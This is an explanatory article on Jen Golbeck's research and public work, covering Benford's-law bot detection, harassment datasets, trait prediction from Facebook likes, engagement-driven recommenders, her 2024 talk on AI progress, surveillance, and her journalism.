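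Golbeck (2015), in *Benford's Law Applies to Online Social Networks*, tested the law on data from Facebook, Twitter, Google Plus, Pinterest and LiveJournal. The samples ranged from 18,298 Facebook users to almost 40 million on Pinterest. Friend and follower counts matched the law closely, with correlations of 0.97 or higher. The exception was the number of accounts that Pinterest users followed, which began with 5 far more often than the law predicts. Golbeck traced this to Pinterest's registration page, which made new users choose at least five interests to follow.

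To test a single account, a program takes everyone the account follows, records how many accounts each of them follows, and compares the first digits of those numbers with Benford's law. Golbeck did this for 21,135 Twitter users who each followed at least 100 accounts. The correlation with the law was above 0.9 for nearly 90% of them and below 0.5 for only 170. She looked at these 170 and judged all but two suspicious. Some were spam accounts, but most belonged to a network of Russian bots (accounts run by software) that posted random fragments of literature and followed one another.

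This is a very low rate of false alarms, but it doesn't measure how many bots the test missed, because Golbeck examined only the accounts with the lowest scores. *Application of the Benford's law to Social bots and Information Operations activities* (Madahali and Hall, 2020) cites an estimate that 8.5% of Twitter users were bots. At that rate, Golbeck's sample would have contained about 1,800 bots, and the test found fewer than a tenth of that number.

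Other researchers doubted that Benford's law holds in social networks at all. In *Benford's Distribution in Complex Networks* (2016), Morzy, Kajdanowicz and Szymański applied 11 statistical tests to 15 real networks, including some of Golbeck's data. Only five networks had any property that fit the law even by a lenient standard. That property was almost always betweenness (how often a person lies on the shortest path between two others) rather than the number of friends. The researchers concluded that Benford's law cannot be used to check whether network data are genuine.

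Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a match. Golbeck argued that with millions of users, a strict test will reject the law over tiny differences. That is true, but correlation can stay very high even when the fit is imperfect. If the share of each digit d were proportional to 1/d, 35% of numbers would start with 1 instead of 30%, and the correlation with Benford's law would still be above 0.99. The evidence therefore shows that the first digits of friend counts roughly fit Benford's law, but Morzy and colleagues have the better case on whether they actually follow it.

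A bot detector can work without an exact law, however, as long as ordinary accounts resemble one another and bots look different. Golbeck gathered more evidence for this in *Benford’s Law can detect malicious social bots* (2019), which covered a larger part of the Russian network, as well as purchased retweets and Facebook likes. By then, about 13,600 accounts in the Russian network were known, and 99.6% of them did not fit the law.

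Independent tests gave mixed results. Madahali and Hall checked whole groups of accounts, using figures such as follower and post counts. In most of their data, genuine users followed Benford's law and bots did not. In one dataset, people and bots behaved alike, which Madahali and Hall thought might be due to how its creators had collected it. They found no consistent pattern in accounts that Twitter had linked to state-backed influence campaigns, which had posted about 25 million tweets. People may run many of these accounts by hand and build their connections much as other users do. The method seems best suited to finding crude, automated networks, and a human moderator would still have to check the accounts it flags.

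Golbeck continued to look for Benford's Law elsewhere. In *Benford's Law applies to word frequency rank*, a 2023 study of five European languages, she also warned that the law can be absent where researchers expect it, such as in the daily closing values of the S&P 500 index.

### Harassment and extremism

Many abusive accounts belong to real people and cannot be identified by their follower counts. A program has to detect their abuse from what they write, and to do that it needs examples that people have already labelled. In 2017 Golbeck and a large team released 35,000 labelled tweets for this purpose.

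The team first used blocklists, which name accounts that users want to avoid, and other sources to find words and hashtags common in abuse. They collected tweets containing these terms and wrote labelling guidelines as they read. The categories included threats, hate speech, direct harassment and "the very worst", with a separate label for tweets that were only potentially offensive. The team wanted to reserve "harassment" for clear and serious cases, so a rude joke or a swear word was not enough.

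About 15% of the tweets counted as harassment. The share across Twitter was presumably much lower, because the team had searched for terms that abusers use. Since most of the collected tweets were harmless, overall accuracy is a poor measure of software trained on them. A program that labeled every tweet harmless would be right about 85% of the time but would find no abuse. More useful measures are the share of abusive tweets a program catches and the share of the tweets it flags that are abusive.

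Getting people to agree on the labels is harder. Guberman and Hemphill (2017), in *Challenges in Modifying Existing Scales for Detecting Harassment in Individual Tweets*, adapted scales that worked for harassment offline and found them unreliable for single tweets. One tweet often lacks the information a reader needs to judge it. "I know where you live" could be a threat from a stranger or a joke between friends, and the twentieth insult in an hour means something different from the first. Golbeck's narrow definition probably makes agreement easier, but it leaves out milder abuse that does harm through repetition. The version of the collection in public use has about 25,000 unique tweets and only two labels, harassing or not, so it also loses the distinction between a threat and a slur.

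Golbeck edited *Online Harassment*, a book Springer published in 2018. In a 2017 article with Summer Ash and Nicole Cabrera, she examined hashtag campaigns against sexism in science as communities where people support one another.

Her studies of narcissism combined her work on personality with her interest in harmful behaviour. In 2016 she published an analysis of the language of narcissists on Twitter. In 2021 and 2022 she worked with Dritjon Gruda and others, using machine learning to study how followers on Twitter respond to narcissistic leaders and whether anxious followers respond differently. She also wrote about extreme beliefs in those years, including reviews in the journal *Science* of books about flat-earth conspiracy theories and political polarisation.

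## Talks, journalism and public views on privacy and AI

Golbeck began explaining trait prediction to general audiences while she was still publishing research on it. In her best-known talk, *Your social media "likes" expose more than you think* (Golbeck, 2013), she warned that companies could use methods like hers to profile people who did not know this was possible. She gave the talk at TEDxMidAtlantic, an independently organised TED event. TED included it in its 2014 Year in Ideas, and it had passed 2.3 million views by early 2020. The *TED Radio Hour* also used it in a segment, St. Louis Public Radio's *What Can Companies Predict From Your Digital Trail?* (2015).

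### What Facebook likes reveal

In the talk, also circulated as *The curly fry conundrum* (Golbeck, 2014), Golbeck retells a *Forbes* story about the retailer Target. The company sent a 15-year-old girl coupons for cribs and nappies two weeks before she told her parents she was pregnant. Target had worked out a "pregnancy score" from ordinary purchases, such as more vitamins than usual or a handbag big enough to hold nappies. It had learned which combinations tend to come before a birth from the records of hundreds of thousands of customers.

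Facebook likes can reveal traits in the same way. Golbeck's main example was that liking a page about curly fries was one of the best predictors of high intelligence. That finding came from Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel (2013), in *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior*.

The researchers studied 58,466 American volunteers who had used a Facebook app called myPersonality and had an average of 170 likes each. They built a table with a row for each person and a column for each of 55,814 likes, and put a 1 wherever a person had liked something. They then compressed the columns into 100 components, each a weighted combination of likes, and used these to predict traits. As in Golbeck's Facebook study, they tested the predictions on people they had left out of the training data.

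| Groups the model had to tell apart | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| African American and white users | 95% |
| Men and women | 93% |
| Gay and straight men | 88% |
| Democrats and Republicans | 85% |
| Christians and Muslims | 82% |
| Gay and straight women | 75% |
| Users and non-users of tobacco, alcohol or drugs | 65–73% |
| People whose parents separated before they were 21, and others | 60% |

These percentages show how often the model would correctly tell apart two people, one from each group, so guessing would score 50%. Judging one person alone is harder. Golbeck imagined starting a company that would sell employers predictions about applicants' drug use. If 21 of 100 applicants took drugs, as in the study, a typical model scoring 73% on this measure would correctly classify about two-thirds of each group. It would flag 14 drug users and 26 people who don't take drugs.

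The intelligence prediction was weaker still. Kosinski and colleagues had test scores for only 1,350 people, and their predictions correlated with those scores at 0.39, which reduces the typical error by about 8% compared with guessing the average for everyone. For openness, the correlation was 0.43 in a sample more than 300 times as large as that of Golbeck's 2011 Facebook study, which reported 0.65. The two studies used different data, but the gap is another reason to doubt the 0.65 figure. Golbeck told her audience that she and her colleagues could predict such traits "quite accurately", which is a fairer description of results for groups than for individuals.

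Kosinski and colleagues saw no obvious connection between curly fries and intelligence, but Golbeck suggested one. People tend to befriend others like themselves, a pattern sociologists call homophily, and likes spread from friend to friend much as diseases do. If an intelligent person started the page or liked it early, their friends would have seen it. Those friends were probably intelligent too, and so were many of their friends. Liking the page therefore became a clue to a person's social circle, regardless of what the page was about.

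Golbeck presented this as a hypothesis, and the study didn't test it. Chance may also have played a part, because with nearly 56,000 likes and only 1,350 test scores, some pages will attract high scorers by luck. If she was right, the page would probably become a weaker clue as people outside the original circle found it.

Golbeck thought a change in the law might be the most effective remedy in some respects, but that politicians were highly unlikely to learn the subject and give users control of their data. She also didn't expect social media companies to give up control soon, because most of them made their money from that data. She put more hope in research. For example, software could warn people that a particular like had made it easier to predict their drug use, and encryption could hide posts from the site itself while letting chosen friends read them. When people objected that her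 own methods would fail if users hid their data, she answered, "for me, that's success", because she wanted people to understand and agree to what software inferred about them.

Both technical remedies have problems. Kosinski and colleagues found that each additional like improved predictions by less than the one before. A warning about the next like would therefore show little added risk to someone with 200 likes, even though the first 200 had already revealed a good deal. Avoiding obvious pages doesn't help much either, since fewer than 5% of the users whom the researchers labelled gay had liked an explicitly gay page. As for encryption, Golbeck herself noted that a company that earns money by reading posts has little reason to carry encrypted ones.

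### Systems that maximise engagement

Golbeck also criticised how platforms decide what to show people. Her two-page essay in *IEEE Intelligent Systems* is titled *Optimizing for Engagement Can Be Harmful. There Are Alternatives* (Golbeck, 2020). Engagement means measurable reactions such as clicks, comments and viewing time. A recommender system that maximises it predicts which item a user is most likely to react to and puts that item first. People react to things that anger them as well as things they find useful, so a false rumour will appear above its correction if the rumour draws more comments.

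Partnership on AI's *Beyond Engagement* covers the wider debate about platforms' reliance on engagement. The possible harms include the spread of conspiracy theories, political polarisation and addictive behaviour, though how far platforms cause them is a complex question. Advertising can't fully explain this reliance, because public-interest organisations such as the BBC also rely on engagement. High engagement can be a good sign, for instance when a story starts a worthwhile debate.

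One alternative is to rank reviews by trust, as Golbeck had done on FilmTrust. But users have to enter those ratings by hand, while a platform can collect clicks without asking.

Her TEDxYouth talk from the same year was called "Society One Algorithm at a Time", according to the University of Maryland's *Jen Golbeck TEDx Talk* (2020). She also spoke online at TEDxMarin in September 2021.

### The 2024 talk on AI progress

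Golbeck returned to TEDxMidAtlantic in 2024 with *Is AI progress stuck?* (Golbeck, 2024), a 13-minute talk about generative AI. TEDxMidAtlantic wrote in its summary that progress had "slowed significantly" since the release of ChatGPT in 2022 and that small improvements had replaced the "exponential" ones promised earlier. The University of Maryland's *TEDx Talks* (2024) described it similarly.

The talk itself may have been more cautious. According to a digest published with the podcast version, Golbeck acknowledged that experts disagreed about how soon AI would reach human-level ability across many kinds of task, known as artificial general intelligence (AGI). She then argued that the limits of existing tools pointed to a plateau rather than rapid progress.

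That forecast was wrong, although others shared it at the time. In February 2025, Fortune (2025) listed "cracks" in the belief that AI would keep improving as companies built larger models. The payments company Klarna had retreated from its full commitment to AI, and Humane had cancelled its wearable AI pin. OpenAI had implicitly acknowledged that it didn't yet have GPT-5 and wouldn't reach it just by adding computers and training data.

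Only the last of these was about how well the underlying models were improving, and it concerned a single method. Developers also trained models by trial and error on problems whose answers a computer could check, and let them work for longer before answering. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. By late 2026, AI had solved long-standing open problems in mathematics, and AI agents were completing programming jobs that would take an experienced developer a day or longer.

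Golbeck's concern about reliability has held up better. Generative AI systems sometimes hallucinate, or present false statements as fact. This happens partly because a language model builds its answer from words that are likely to come next, so an invented court case can look as likely as a real one. Golbeck pointed out that even tools sold as free of hallucinations produced them, and questioned whether existing technology could solve the problem.

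How much this matters depends on how easily someone can check the answer. In mathematics, a proof-checking program can reject an argument with a faulty step, and programmers can run tests on code. No program can decide with the same certainty whether a legal brief describes an earlier case fairly. A lawyer has to read the case, and if that takes as long as writing the brief, the tool has saved no time. Small error rates also add up. If a model gets each of 20 independent facts right 98% of the time, all 20 will be right only about 67% of the time.

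Golbeck also expected trouble with training data, because developers needed more of it, reliable data was hard to find, and AI was filling the web with poor material. New models might then learn from the mistakes of old ones and produce still more errors. The shortage did not stop progress, partly because developers learned to make some of their own training data. For example, a model can attempt a mathematics problem many times, and the developer can keep only the attempts that a checker accepts. This breaks the cycle Golbeck described, but it works less well for history or health advice, where checking is harder. It also doesn't help people who come across the poor material on the web.

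Golbeck accepted that AI might displace some workers but thought widespread replacement unlikely. According to the digest, her reason was the economics of AI, including competition from cheap open-source tools. That competition makes it harder for a company that has spent billions on a model to charge for it, but it also makes replacing workers cheaper. The cost of checking AI's work is a better argument for her conclusion, though it will weaken if the systems become more reliable. Her forecast may still prove right, but it can no longer rely on a plateau in AI progress.

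Golbeck regarded the fear that AGI would take over humanity as a distraction from the harm that AI was already doing. She argued partly that AGI did not seem close, a point that continued progress has weakened. Prominent researchers were still warning in 2026 that people could lose control of advanced AI. Her other argument, about priorities, doesn't depend on when AGI arrives. It rests on the assumption that attention to one danger takes attention away from the other, which is not always true. Testing a model before release, for instance, can uncover both kinds of problem.

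Of AI's existing harms, Golbeck was most concerned about misinformation and bias. A model trained on past hiring decisions can learn to favour the same kinds of people that employers favoured. She argued that attempts to correct bias often created new problems. In early 2024, for example, after Google had tuned its Gemini image generator to show a wide range of people, users who asked for German soldiers from 1943 got some pictures of soldiers of several races.

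Better models alone don't solve bias, because a more capable model may reproduce an unfair pattern more accurately. Golbeck's advice to deal with bias before using such systems widely is therefore as relevant now as it was in 2024. She ended by arguing that human intelligence is more than productivity, and that AI was unlikely to reproduce human connection, emotion and creativity.

### Surveillance and "data colonialism"

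On June 13, 2026, Golbeck was one of 15 speakers at TED Democracy Philadelphia, according to the UMD College of Information. She spoke about surveillance. In *How surveillance tech erodes your privacy* (Golbeck), she argues that companies and governments have built a system of "data colonialism" that tracks people's movements, searches and habits for profit and control. The scholars Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias had popularised the term, which compares the mass collection of personal data to the way colonial powers took land and resources. The comparison is loose, since people still have their data after a company copies it, although they lose control over its use.

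One of her examples was the automated licence-plate camera. The United States has more than 100,000 of them, according to Recall's summary of the talk, *How Surveillance Tech Erodes Your Privacy* (2026). The cameras record when and where each vehicle passes, along with its make, colour, distinguishing marks and bumper stickers, so police can identify a car even without its plate. Over time, the records show where a driver goes. Golbeck warned that officers could use them to stalk people.

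This is a harder problem for individuals than the one in her 2013 talk, because many people can't avoid driving past cameras the way they can stop liking Facebook pages. TED describes the talk as offering advice on fighting back, starting with the devices in people's own homes. That advice may limit what a phone or smart speaker collects, but it won't affect roadside police cameras.

In 2013 Golbeck had little hope that national politicians would act on privacy, but local governments may be easier to persuade. Selinger and Ramjee (2026), in *Americans Shrugged Off Surveillance. Then Came Flock and Data Centers*, describe towns and public agencies cancelling or declining to renew contracts with Flock, a company that runs a network of such cameras. They argue that people resist surveillance once it becomes noticeable. Local politics may be less effective against profiles based on likes or searches,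 because people can't see them being made.

### Radio, journalism and photography

Much of Golbeck's early journalism gave readers the kind of practical knowledge that her 2013 talk had called for. Her CV lists several articles for *Slate* from 2013 and 2014, on what happens to Facebook posts that people type but don't publish, how to delete all of one's Facebook activity, and the unclear privacy policies of apps that track location. In an April 2014 article for *The Atlantic*, she used a hoax about toilets to discuss the future of surveillance. She later taught *Taking Control of Your Personal Data* for The Great Courses.

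She was also a regular guest host of *The Kojo Nnamdi Show*, a talk programme on Washington public radio, according to a 2018 conference biography from NAPFA, an association of financial advisers. She hosted the books segment of *Science* magazine's podcast too. Many of her talks were to business groups. Between 2017 and 2019 she gave keynotes to banks, estate agents and insurers, including six at events for JPMorgan Chase.

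From 2020 to 2023, Golbeck served on the Federation of American Scientists' COVID-19 task force, working on data and technology. In January 2021, six days after the attack on the US Capitol, *Wired* published her opinion piece arguing that there was no excuse for ignoring warnings of domestic terrorism. She had studied extremism through online data, and she then began to report on it in person.

Golbeck wrote about the QAnon conspiracy movement and followed Donald Trump's supporters during the 2024 campaign. During Trump's second term she covered protests against immigration enforcement in Los Angeles, Chicago and Minneapolis. She reported from Ukraine in 2025, and in 2026 she spent time with the Proud Boys, a far-right group, in North Carolina. *Esquire* and *HuffPost* have published her articles, and the Associated Press has carried her photographs of protests and political events. For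 the 2026 talk, TED introduced her as a journalist as well as a computer scientist and professor.

Many people know Golbeck for her dogs instead. Porchlight Books describes her as the creator of The Golden Ratio, a popular social media account about the golden retrievers she rescues, many of them old or in need of special medical care. Dogs had already appeared in her 2011 study of social networks for pets and their owners. She and Stacey Colino wrote *The Purest Bond* (2023), about the relationship between people and dogs, and she published *Think Like a Dog* in 2026.
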